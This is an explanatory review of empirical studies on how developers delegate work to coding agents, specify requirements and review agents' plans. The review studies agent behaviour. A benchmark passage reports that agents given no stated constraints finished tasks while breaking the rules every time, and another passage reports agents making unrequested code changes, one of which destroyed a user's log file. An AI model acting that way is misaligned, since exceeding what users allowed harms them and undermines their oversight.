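# How developers and knowledge workers negotiate plans with AI agents: the empirical studies

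## Agents, plans and the kinds of evidence

A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a code repository (the files that make up a piece of software), edits files and runs commands over many steps. A deep-research agent plans and runs many searches, reads the sources and writes a long cited report. People use both for jobs that would take a person hours, and the agent often starts by proposing a list of steps, which the user can accept, change or reject. Since the early 2020s, researchers have observed, interviewed and surveyed people, mostly programmers, who work with AI tools, and have logged their activity. The researchers want to know how people settle on a plan with an agent, and what people do when the agent departs from it.

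*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model running in a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a task description. The model's reply either ends the task or calls a tool, such as a file search or a test run. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. It may ask the user for permission before a sensitive call, and users can set permissions for each tool, from always allowed to never allowed.

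### One session

Suppose a developer maintains a small web application that shows monthly sales figures. She asks an agent to add a button that exports the monthly report as a CSV file (a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program opens). She has switched on plan mode, a setting in which the agent may only investigate and propose a plan until the user accepts it. The agent reads the repository and returns a plan, a written proposal of the steps it intends to take. It will install a library for writing CSV files, write the export function, put a button on the report page and add a test.

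She makes two changes to the plan and then accepts it. The agent should write the CSV file with a library the project already has, and the dates in the file must look like the dates on the page. Each of these is now a commitment, meaning a requirement or choice that the user put into the plan and that the accepted plan contains. When a user and an agent draft and revise a plan together before the work starts, they are co-planning.

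The agent then edits four files and asks to run the test suite. Allowing or refusing a single action like this is action approval, which people easily confuse with accepting a plan. Her approval of the test command doesn't establish that the export works the way she wanted. Halfway through, the agent pauses on its own to ask whether refunds should appear as negative numbers, which is a check-in. If she had stopped the agent mid-task herself, that would have been an interruption.

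At the end she gets a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The dates are in the wrong format. Writing them that way was a divergent substep, a step that departs from the accepted plan or from what the user meant. The definition includes both because if the agent had left out refunds without asking, it would have followed the plan exactly and still got the export wrong. She replies that the dates are wrong, which is pushback, a user message that corrects, rejects or complains about what the agent did. The agent fixes them and opens a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before anyone merges it into the project. If the whole design had been unworkable, she might have reverted everything and written the export by hand, or restarted from a fresh request. Either would count as abandonment.

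Suppose instead that she had glanced at the first file of the diff and merged all of it. That would be overtrust if neither the agent's record nor her own check justified relying on it that much. One possible cause is habituation, in which repeated exposure to similar requests weakens attention, so that the fortieth permission prompt gets less thought than the first. Another is review fatigue, in which people check less carefully as the volume or length of the material grows.

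A deep-research session proceeds in much the same way. A user asks an agent to compare heat-pump subsidies in four countries. The agent proposes which years and kinds of source to cover, the user removes one item and adds another, and the agent later delivers a report. But there is no diff or test suite, so the user has to open the source to check a claim.

Negotiating a plan is the whole exchange in which the user and agent settle the steps. It covers the proposal, edits, objections, questions, and anything either of them reopens after work begins. The two need not have opposed interests, and the agent in the example had no stake in the new library.

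### What a plan can do

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) examines what it takes for two parties to do something together when each carries out only part of it. He starts from one person's plans. Someone who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month buys a plane ticket and rules out going to Paris then, but leaves open how he will get from the airport to her house. Plans are partial in this way, and a rational planner fills them in over time, keeps them consistent and does not reopen them without new information.

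Bratman offers a set of conditions sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether weaker ones would also do. When two people share an intention to travel to Boston, each intends that they make the trip, partly by way of the other's intention and through subplans that mesh, meaning subplans they can carry out together. Each person's intention persists only if the other's does, and all of this is more or less in the open between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates meshing with two people who both intend to paint a house. If one plans to paint it green all over and the other plans to paint it purple all over, they do not share an intention to paint it. Subplans that mesh only by luck are not enough, because partners must also be disposed to repair a clash if one turns up. They may, however, have quite different reasons for taking part.

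The CSV library was a small case of green and purple. The developer and the agent had the same goal but incompatible ways of reaching it, and she found out when the disagreement was still only one line of text. The practical half of Bratman's idea is that the parts of the work have to fit together, and someone has to notice when they stop fitting. We can use this without settling whether a language model has intentions in Bratman's sense.

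Most of the empirical studies speak of collaboration, delegation, steering or trust rather than using Bratman's vocabulary, and respondents may understand these everyday words differently. In the survey behind *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), roughly a third of the agent users preferred to collaborate on a simple, low-risk task they could have delegated. Some users would not collaborate even on a difficult one. The researchers suspect that respondents differ fundamentally, not only by degree, in how they see collaboration with an agent. They also found that togetherness, often a goal of collaboration, was rarely mentioned explicitly. Relating such answers to Bratman's "meshing subplans" therefore requires some interpretation.

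*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) grew out of studies of people struggling to use a photocopier. Lucy Suchman was a doctoral student in anthropology at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Xerox had advertised the copier with a figure in a white lab coat and the promise that users need only press the green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. When Suchman filmed colleagues trying to use it, scientists and engineers had trouble too. Other researchers then built a computerised adviser for the copier, on the theory that people act by executing plans and that a machine can help by working out which plan they are following. Suchman also filmed people using the adviser, and they still struggled.

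Suchman concluded that plans are resources for people's practical deliberation and do not determine the course of action. A plan stated in advance has to be vague to leave room for circumstances nobody can foresee. She compared it to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller has the terrain in front of him, and which is useful only if he keeps matching it to the terrain as he goes. Suchman held that the argument still stood in the second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, two decades later.

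Bratman and Suchman disagree about how much a plan governs. For Bratman, someone who drops a plan for no new reason can be criticized. Suchman treats plans more as things people form beforehand, consult when an activity runs into trouble, and cite afterwards to make sense of what they did. But both think that a plan leaves a great deal out, and this point matters most for agents. No plan short enough to read would have covered refunds, time zones and the column separator. The developer settled what was in the plan by accepting it and left the agent to fill in the rest.

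### From code completion to agents

The research began with GitHub Copilot, a simpler tool than an agent. Released in 2021, it suggested the next line or block of code as the programmer typed, and there was little to negotiate beyond accepting or ignoring the suggestion. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people program with it and identified two modes of use. In acceleration, the programmer already knows the next step, accepts short suggestions at a glance and finds long ones a nuisance. (One participant looked at a 16-line suggestion for four seconds before saying "Oh God, no.") In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed, writes prompts as comments, compares several suggestions and checks them more thoroughly. People got into acceleration mainly by breaking the task into small pieces they understood, and knowing the programming language well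 seemed to matter less. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured how programmers spent their time by having 21 of them label recordings of their own sessions, segment by segment. Checking suggestions took more time than any other activity, at 22.4% of session time, compared with about 14% for writing new code. All the activities specific to working with Copilot, including waiting for it and wording prompts, added up to 51.5%.

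With coding agents, programmers went from judging single lines to judging finished changes, so it made sense to look at the intended steps first. Robbes and colleagues date this shift to 2025, when agents went from promising academic work to products that every major AI laboratory sold. They estimate that by October of that year, 15 to 19% of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, showed traces of a coding agent. By 2026 plan modes had spread beyond programming. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tested a prototype for spreadsheet agents with 24 people, and Microsoft used the findings in designing Plan Mode for Excel. The older distinction between acceleration and exploration probably still applies to plans. Someone in acceleration can compare a proposed plan with the one they already have in mind, whereas someone exploring is asking the agent to break down the task and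 has less to compare the plan with.

### Where the evidence comes from

What researchers know about this comes from observed sessions, interviews and surveys, controlled experiments, and usage logs. Each goes wrong in its own way.

Observation records behaviour that leaves no other trace, such as reading a suggestion twice and then ignoring it. Barke and colleagues asked participants to talk while they worked, and learned that people in acceleration judge a suggestion by looking for an expected function name or the right loop structure, without really reading it. But observational studies are small and often unrealistic. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), which followed developers through 269 prompts on 33 software issues, is about as large as they get. In the study by Barke and colleagues, the core task lasted 20 to 40 minutes, and for two of the four tasks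 the researchers wrote both the chat application and a cryptographic interface for it, so that some of the code would be unfamiliar to everyone. This is a sensible way to study exploration, but it shows little about how someone treats an agent in a codebase she has maintained for years.

With interviews and surveys, researchers can reach more people and ask them for reasons. But the answers are perceptions, and people can badly misjudge their own work with AI. Robbes and colleagues recount an early 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and others in which developers believed that an AI code editor had cut their task times by 20%, when it had lengthened them by 19%. People who say in a survey that they always read the plan may be similarly mistaken.

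Only a controlled experiment can show that a feature caused a difference. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students did the same type of task twice, once with Copilot and once with the agent OpenHands, for 40 minutes each and in random order. With the agent, correctness rose by 35% on average and the students put in about half as much time. But none of them had used a coding agent before, and many of the tasks came from large public projects such as scikit-learn, which few students will have contributed to, so the experiment is poorly suited to studying habituation. Experiments on plan review are no larger. In the one behind *Waypoint* (2026), 16 developers produced 32 accepted plans.

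Usage logs, by contrast, cover huge numbers of real sessions but give little idea of what the person was thinking. The worst gap is silent rejection, because a developer who reads a plan, closes the window and does the job herself looks much the same in the log as one who took a break. Acceptance is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the person approves of a suggestion or only that she wants to examine it. Mozannar and colleagues compared Copilot's event log with labels supplied by their participants, and found people accepting suggestions in order to check them properly afterwards. When the checking after acceptance was counted, the average time spent on such a suggestion rose from about 3 seconds to 15. People went on to edit 53% of the suggestions they had accepted in this way, against 18% of those they had checked first.

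Logs that record whole conversations, such as the SWE-chat collection of coding-agent sessions, preserve what users typed, including their pushback. Public repositories show much less. Robbes and colleagues point out that a commit (a saved change) usually doesn't show the prompt, how closely anyone supervised the agent or, for several popular agents, which model did the work. In their example, differences in merge rates can reflect workflow rather than quality. Codex users mostly iterate in private before they open a pull request, while Copilot's agent opens a draft and revises it in public. In October 2025 projects merged 86.6% of the pull requests from OpenAI's agent Codex and 63.2% of those from Copilot's agent, but excluding drafts raises Copilot's figure to 93.1%.

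All of these findings depend on the model people were using at the time. Mozannar and colleagues studied the Copilot of August 2022, and Chen and colleagues ran OpenHands on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which by late 2026 is several generations old. Figures for how often an agent gets a task right go out of date within months. Findings about how long a person needs to read a plan, or how attention holds up over a long diff, should age more slowly because human readers haven't changed. Even so, a user who checks everything because the agent fails half the time may check very differently once it fails one time in fifty.

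Some of the studies also come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Three of the four people who wrote *Reading Between the Lines* worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they recruited their participants inside their own organisation. Three of the four who wrote *Code with Me or for Me?* list an affiliation with All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands. The paper still reports that participants wanted a better understanding of what the agent had done, and a company is often the only party with the logs or the means to ship what a study recommends. The Excel study has the closest ties to a product. Its acknowledgements thank the team that built the feature, and its conclusion mentions continuing positive feedback since release, which nobody outside Microsoft can check.

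## What people hand over and how they specify it

Before the agent proposed anything, the developer with the sales application had made three decisions. She handed over the export button instead of writing it herself, let the agent edit files freely but made it ask before running commands, and described the whole job in one sentence. These decisions can vary independently, so they shouldn't be treated as a single measure of how much she trusts the agent. Someone can write ten pages of requirements and still approve every command by hand, or type one line and let the agent work unsupervised. Findings about how much freedom people give an agent therefore don't show how much they write down for it.

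### Whether to delegate

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, over five weeks in August and September 2026. LinkedIn posts and referrals reached mainly North Americans, so the researchers recruited people from elsewhere through Prolific, a paid research-participation site. They received 583 submissions and excluded almost two-thirds. They first removed 122 using simple rules, including unfinished surveys, failed attention checks, duplicates and five in which the respondent identified as a bot or language model. They removed another 251 for being completed too quickly. Completion times in the LinkedIn sample fell into a fast group and a slow group, and the researchers set the cutoff at 13 minutes, where a response was equally likely to belong to either. They removed the last seven, including one with an answer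 that began "A strong survey response would be:", after reading the responses by hand.

The screening probably also removed some honest participants who read quickly. But it is unlikely to have produced the main results, because they pointed the same way in both groups and the time limit removed nobody from Prolific. The more important limitation here is that everyone in the sample currently uses agents, half of them daily, so people who tried delegation and gave up are missing.

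Even these users do some work without an agent, 59% because doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, 51% because they want to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% because guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Better agents should make the first and third reasons less common. They will have less effect on the second, since someone who wants to learn how a parser works gains little from having an agent write one.

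In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 99 experienced developers between August and October 2025 and watched 13 others at work. ("Vibing" means accepting generated code without reviewing it.) From the open-ended answers, they counted how many people named each kind of task as suitable for an agent and how many named it as unsuitable.

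| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic, domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 |

These counts include only people who happened to mention a task, so although seven respondents complained about vague tasks, the other 92 weren't necessarily happy with them. The researchers emailed people active in repositories for AI tools, and about 6% replied, so the sample probably favours enthusiasts. The row on complex tasks is probably out of date. But the same feature could count as a well-defined plan or a vague request depending on how somebody wrote it up, so people partly decide whether to delegate a task by asking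 whether they can specify it.

What developers delegate also varies with their position in a project. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 9,427 pull requests made with four coding agents up to August 2025. They ranked developers by how many of a project's pull requests each had written or reviewed, then called the top fifth "core" and the rest "peripheral". Core developers used agents more for documentation and tests, whereas peripheral developers used them about evenly for bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests. One reading is that the people who know a project best keep the work that depends on that knowledge. But the researchers sorted only accepted pull requests by purpose, so their comparison would miss any difficult features that core developers delegated and then discarded.

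### How much autonomy to grant

People also choose how closely to supervise the work they hand over. Wu and colleagues had respondents rate 11 development activities from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (the agent works independently). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. Ratings varied widely within each activity. For example, 12% still supervised testing closely, and 13% let the agent work independently on planning.

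The researchers then split up this variation with a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer + activity + remainder

The developer term is a person's general tendency to give agents more or less freedom than average. The activity term is how much an activity, such as testing, shifts that freedom for everyone. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 32.7%) and differences between activities for 2.1% (0.4 to 4.8%). Neither term accounts for the remaining 70.3%. Under the model, two ratings by the same developer for different activities correlate at about 0.28, and two ratings of the same activity by different developers at about 0.02. If Anna lets an agent write tests unattended, we learn a little about how she handles documentation and almost nothing about how Ben handles tests.

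The kind of work may matter more than the activity term suggests, because that term captures only the differences on which developers agree. If half of them gave the agent a lot of autonomy on tests and little on documentation, and the other half did the opposite, the activity would matter to every developer, but the averages would be equal and the whole effect would be counted in the remainder. Wu and colleagues list such personal patterns as one possible source of the 70.3%, along with unmeasured factors and measurement error. With one rating per person and activity, the model can't separate these. "Planning" also covers both a weekend project and a hospital system, which respondents did not rate separately. Even the 27.6% may be somewhat inflated, because people who favour the high end of any scale add to it.

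Developers in the survey shared almost no common ranking of activities by how much freedom an agent should have. This is odd, because respondents to an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers said they would accept less agent autonomy where they were responsible for the outcome. Wu and colleagues suspect that habit and convenience take over in practice. They also point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which discourages developers from supervising security work more closely than tests.

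Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who decides what during a session, using transcripts rather than self-ratings. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

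Each user prompt led to about 10 actions by the agent. The figure fell to about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and rose to about 16 where the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The typical division of labour is far from full delegation, though the agent's 30% share of the planning is not small. These percentages are based on a list of decisions, in which choosing a database may count for no more than deciding to skip a test.

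Anthropic also rated each user's expertise on five levels, from novice to expert, based on the task rather than the person's job title. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Sessions rated novice reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that a model judged the person to have achieved the goal and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests. People in software jobs reached it in about 30% of their sessions and everyone else in about 26%, so knowing the problem seems to matter more than being a programmer. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without any code being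 written, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else's.

The findings on expertise are partly circular because the classifier inferred expertise from how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. Someone whose session goes smoothly has fewer chances to look like a novice. The comparison of success rates controls for the type and value of the work, its subject, the month and the user's broad occupation, but this can't remove the circularity. Similar controls shrink the result on actions considerably, from a raw increase of 140% (five actions to 12) to an adjusted difference of 9% per level, or roughly 40% from the bottom of the scale to the top. If precise framing is part of what "expertise" means in this data, some of the benefit attributed to expertise comes from giving good instructions.

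### The whole issue or one piece at a time

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), which has also circulated as *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, gives the closest view of how people divide up a job for an agent. The researchers watched 19 Microsoft developers for about an hour each. Each developer worked on open issues (unresolved bug reports and feature requests) in a public codebase they had already contributed to, using the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four of the 33 issues dropped out for outside reasons, such as doubts about whether the bug was real. The developers ended up satisfied with the patch for 16 of the remaining 29.

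Ten of the 17 participants who worked on GitHub issues began with a "one-shot" strategy, giving the agent the entire issue description and asking it to solve the problem. Other participants divided the issue into subtasks, asked for one at a time, and moved on when they were satisfied. Developers who worked incrementally succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who used the one-shot strategy. They also used 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0.

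That is a big gap, but it is based on 29 issues, and the participants chose their own strategy. One said they trusted the agent with self-contained issues and gave it more direction on those that touched several parts of the codebase. If others did the same, the incremental approach did better on harder issues, and its true advantage is larger. But the participants who split up their issues also read the existing code more often (on 83% of issues, against 60%) and put more of their own knowledge into their requests for code. Either habit could explain some of their success. Feature requests also took an average of 11.2 prompts and bugs 6.3, so the difference in prompts may partly reflect who happened to pick a feature.

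A developer can hand over a whole issue and still leave much of the task unspecified, because a GitHub bug report tends to describe a symptom and omit the project's conventions. The study compares a single underspecified request with a series of small requests. It has no group that wrote a thorough specification and then let the agent work on its own.

It does record when developers supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers define expert knowledge as information the agent could not have worked out from the issue or its surroundings, such as a team's habit of not setting an upper limit on a dependency's version. Developers supplied some in 49% of the prompts that asked for a new change and in 65% of those that asked the agent to refine one. Among the 12 participants in managerial roles, the difference was wider, 45% against 75%. Kumar and colleagues compare this to good engineering managers,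 who leave the implementation to the engineer and then give feedback. It may also be that people can't list in advance everything an agent doesn't know, and a wrong answer reminds them. The researchers note that developers may find it hard to foresee which information will matter. Developers succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they supplied expert knowledge at some point, compared with 2 of the 7 where they supplied none.

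Developers in the study followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts, although they could have done something else in the meantime. They stopped the agent during only 11% of prompts, rejected its code 10% of the time, and returned to an earlier checkpoint on 15% of issues. More often they asked for repairs, and 52% of their prompts for code were requests to rework something the agent had already written. The agent often did more than they asked, changing code after 38% of the prompts that did not request a code change. Sometimes this was welcome, and one participant said that it "anticipated what I wanted to do". Another lost a log file they were reading because the agent ran some tests.

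Both 38% figures, for one-shot success and for unrequested changes, come from an early-2025 model and don't predict how a late-2026 agent would perform. Only three participants had used Cursor before, and participants were told to use the AI for everything except small manual edits, so people would presumably switch to manual editing more readily in their ordinary work. The finding that people supply expert knowledge late should generalize better, since it depends mainly on what they can recall.

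### Requirements that arrive along the way

A sample of nineteen people may not be representative. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 11,579 real sessions with the assistants in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They contain 74,998 messages by 899 developers, who had saved their chat histories to public repositories between September 2024 and March 2026. A language model labelled each message by the developer's goal, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of two human coders on a test set of 400 messages.

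In total, 5.9% of messages asked for something new, 24.8% asked the assistant to adjust existing or unfinished code, and 7.2% redirected it when the code ran but didn't do what the user wanted. Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones (1,003 characters against 499) and four times as likely to request something new. Later messages were often very short, such as "Nope, still gray.", and a third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer. Tang and colleagues call this pattern progressive specification and contrast it with describing the full task up front.

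The percentages alone don't establish the contrast. Developers request a feature once but can adjust it many times, so requests for new things will be a minority whether the first message was a sentence or a ten-page document. The content of the later messages is better evidence. Some corrected a misreading, but others added requirements that nobody had stated before or that had changed, as when a developer asked to go back to a library they had apparently dropped. More than half of all sessions ended within three messages, which leaves little room for gradual refinement. About 9% of the longer sessions opened with a substantial set of instructions followed by little more than "continue", so up-front specification does occur in these logs.

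The dataset has other gaps. Two-thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, and the researchers excluded 1,705 sessions with command-line agents, which work independently for longer. They also did not measure code quality, so the logs show that people specify progressively but not whether they should.

*From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey about experience and AI-assisted coding, found that professionals reported more back-and-forth with the tool than non-developers, who supplied less context. The groups did not differ in planning the task before prompting.

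The developers observed by Huang, Reyna and colleagues combined detailed plans with small requests. Eleven of the 13 were building something new, and all 11 kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Two of the plans had 70 and 71 steps, but neither developer let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. Across all 13 participants, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. One participant requested a feature to score annotations and specified the data types, the keys to listen for and where on the screen the score should appear, but asked the agent to do only step 1.

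These developers wrote down a great deal in advance and still looked at the output every few minutes, so specifying first and iterating are compatible.

### When stating the requirement first pays

The case for fuller specification sounds obvious, because an agent can't satisfy a requirement that it doesn't know. But stating requirements takes effort, and many of them the agent would have got right anyway or the user would have spotted and fixed in seconds. For a single requirement, it pays to state it first when

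s < p × [d × r + (1 − d) × h]

Here s is the effort of working out the requirement and writing it down, and p is how much stating it lowers the chance of a mistake. (That chance may not fall to zero, as the developer found when the agent got her dates wrong despite the plan.) If a mistake happens, d is the chance that the user notices it in the output, r is the effort of noticing and repairing it, and h is the harm if the user misses it.

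Whether a requirement is worth stating can depend entirely on how likely the user is to notice a mistake. As an invented example, suppose that a requirement takes one minute to state, that stating it lowers the chance of a mistake by ten percentage points, and that a mistake takes four minutes to fix. If the user is certain to notice the mistake, leaving the requirement out adds an average of 0.4 minutes of fixing, so it is faster to wait and see. If one mistake in ten instead goes unnoticed and wastes a working day of 480 minutes, leaving the requirement out loses about five minutes on average, so stating it is clearly better.

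Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, provide a test of this, although with no people in it. They took 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a report from access logs, and wrote a complete version of each. They then made six further versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The context covers things like which input file to use, and the constraints cover what the agent may touch and which approvals it needs. Five mid-2026 models ran each version in four different harnesses, three times each, for 20,160 runs in all. These are the results for the complete version and for the three in which information was missing:

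| Missing from the task | Completed | Completed within the constraints | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

When the goal was missing, most runs finished without the required result, which a user would usually notice. When the context was missing, the agents also used over 50% more tokens (the chunks of text a model processes, and a rough measure of cost), plausibly on searching through candidate sources. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished just as often but broke the rules every time, and someone who looked only at the finished output would have had no reason to suspect it.

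The zero is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers put forbidden tools and sources within the agent's reach and scored it against rules it had never seen. In ordinary work, an agent will often keep within an unstated limit by luck or common sense. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the inequality. If the export file must leave out customers' names, the developer has to say so, because a file that includes them will open just as well in a spreadsheet.

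A user can't count on the agent to ask for missing information. In three of the four harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only about 9 to 11% of the underspecified runs, and in the fourth they asked in 27%. Huang, Li and colleagues estimated that if every request had received a full answer, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% in runs where the goal was missing. In runs where the constraints were missing, and the agent had little reason to ask about rules it didn't know about, success would have risen only from zero to 3.2%.

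Specifying everything has drawbacks too, as the people who have tried hardest to do it report. In spec-driven development, developers and agents first write a specification, and the agent then builds from it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for this approach, and an analysis of Reddit discussions and 266 public repositories. Most practitioners used specifications selectively, writing them for large new features and skipping them for small tasks, bugs, one-off scripts and prototypes. Specifications were also skipped when work was urgent, and one interviewee said that a fix for a live system leaves no time for the whole procedure. In the repositories, an estimated 82% of specifications described new features.

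Most participants thought that specifications made the agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. One interviewee found direct prompting "way better" than a detailed plan. A team that had worked from specifications for months wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." None of this is a controlled comparison, but these people had adopted the practice, and one might have expected more of them to be sure that it helped.

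Part of the effort is worthwhile. Several practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that drafting a specification with an agent showed them what they had not yet decided. One reads the agent's draft and asks, "is that what I want?" This is also a way of discovering requirements from the agent's output, but the practitioner does it by reading a page of text, before the agent has changed four files. Even a careful draft did not settle everything, because the practitioners' intentions kept developing as they built.

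For some requirements s is close to infinite, because people don't know the answer until they see a candidate. Appearance is the usual example. It is also usually easy to check, and in the study by Kumar and colleagues the developers resolved all five bugs that concerned only the interface. But it isn't always easy to correct, and one developer told Huang, Reyna and colleagues about trying and failing about 30 times to get an animated banner right. An obvious mistake can still have a large r if the user can't explain what is wrong with it.

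As agents work for longer between prompts, r goes up, because more code rests on a wrong guess by the time anyone looks. That is as much a reason to check results sooner as to write more in advance. The developers who ran their 70-step plans a few steps at a time did both.

A discovered requirement is also easily lost. Agarwal and colleagues note that when developers state their intent only in a chat, it disappears with the session, and neither a colleague nor the next agent can read it. The next agent may then repeat the mistake, which incurs r again. An easy remedy is to add the requirement to the specification once it is discovered, but 81.5% of the specification files in their repositories have only one recorded commit. Some of that is by design, since the most common tool in the sample creates a new document for each change. Even so, there is little sign of people going back to record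 what they learned.

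## Reviewing a plan before the agent starts

In plan review, a person reads the steps an agent proposes and accepts, changes or rejects them before the work begins. The developer with the sales application did this when she changed the library and the dates. In code review, which people easily confuse with plan review, a person checks the diff after the agent has written the code. A plan only forecasts what the agent will do, so the developer couldn't run or test it, and the dates still came out wrong although the plan had them right.

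Users also seem to treat plan review differently from action approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

Someone reading a plan may be checking that the agent understood the request or that its proposal will work. Suppose a developer asks for an export button on the monthly report, and the plan puts it on the page of yearly totals. She'll notice immediately because she knows what she asked for. Suppose instead that the plan puts the button in the right place but builds the whole file in memory, and her hosting provider shuts down any program that uses too much memory. This plan matches her request, so she'll catch the problem only if she knows roughly how much memory the export needs and what the provider allows.

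The usual contents of a plan help more with checking the agent's understanding. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files from open-source projects most often contained implementation steps, the files and locations to change, and testing. The researchers suggest that a plan missing any of these is probably too vague to work from. But a plan can contain all three and still rest on a false assumption about the hosting provider.

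### Planning together as oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents professionally, 12 of them daily. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the participants, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. Most participants worked at well-resourced companies where the cost of running an agent hardly mattered.

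The researchers identified four forms of oversight. In "a priori control", developers configure the agent before giving it a task, for example by listing things it must never delete. In co-planning, they settle the goals and the approach with the agent. "Real-time monitoring" means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary, and "post hoc review" means checking and correcting what it produced. The researchers acknowledge that this division partly follows from their interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run.

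Participants talked most about reviewing an agent's work after it finished, and they rarely monitored the agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because participants delegated small tasks. In production software, an agent might run for less than a minute, so there was little to watch. Agents now often work for hours, and developers who managed without monitoring in 2025 may find that a good plan and a final check leave too much of the work unobserved.

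In this study, co-planning includes dividing up the task and giving the agent pieces of code to start from, as well as drafting and revising a plan together. This is meant to settle choices that the agent might otherwise make badly or inconsistently. One participant had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part. Others asked the agent about its proposals, for instance "why do you think we need two classes?" Another participant had an agent explain the specification and research the issue, asked it questions until there was enough context, and then had a final agent turn the result into a prompt for the coding agent.

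Developers divided tasks into small pieces with few side effects that they could test separately. One participant explained that the agent has little to decide when a function's input and output format are known. With a bigger piece, it has to make decisions without knowing the rest of the application, and the result may fit poorly. Small pieces also limit the changes to a few files, which makes code review easier. But dividing a task this way requires some idea of how the solution will be structured, which someone new to the codebase may not have.

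When describing the approach doesn't work, developers sometimes write part of the solution themselves. One participant found that planning was "not getting to the point", so they wrote the core of the solution and left the rest to the agent. Our developer could have written the one line that formats a date and told the agent to use it everywhere. That would have left less room for error than asking for dates that look like the ones on the page.

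It is hard to know how much detail to give an agent. Participants said that a standard problem with well-known solutions needs little, whereas one that depends on a system's own logs and metrics needs a lot. For tasks in between, they often couldn't tell in advance. One participant told the agent to use Python even though this seemed obvious. Another gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T, where the agent simply adds T to the route instead of adding a parameter for the length of the break. At some point, explaining such details takes more effort than the agent saves.

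Reviewing the agent's plan can help with this, because the developer sees how the agent interpreted her instructions before she adds more. If the plan contains the line "add T as a stop", she can correct it. If the plan is as vague as her request and only contains "support breaks", she can't tell which version she will get.

These findings all come from developers' reports of their own habits. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure whether people who planned more got better software, and some participants later relied on the plan instead of reading the code. Huang and colleagues, who observed experienced developers, offer a similar explanation of why developers put effort into planning. They suggest that agents lack the developer's knowledge of the project, so leaving the implementation to them leads to frustrating rounds of correction.

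### How carefully people read plans

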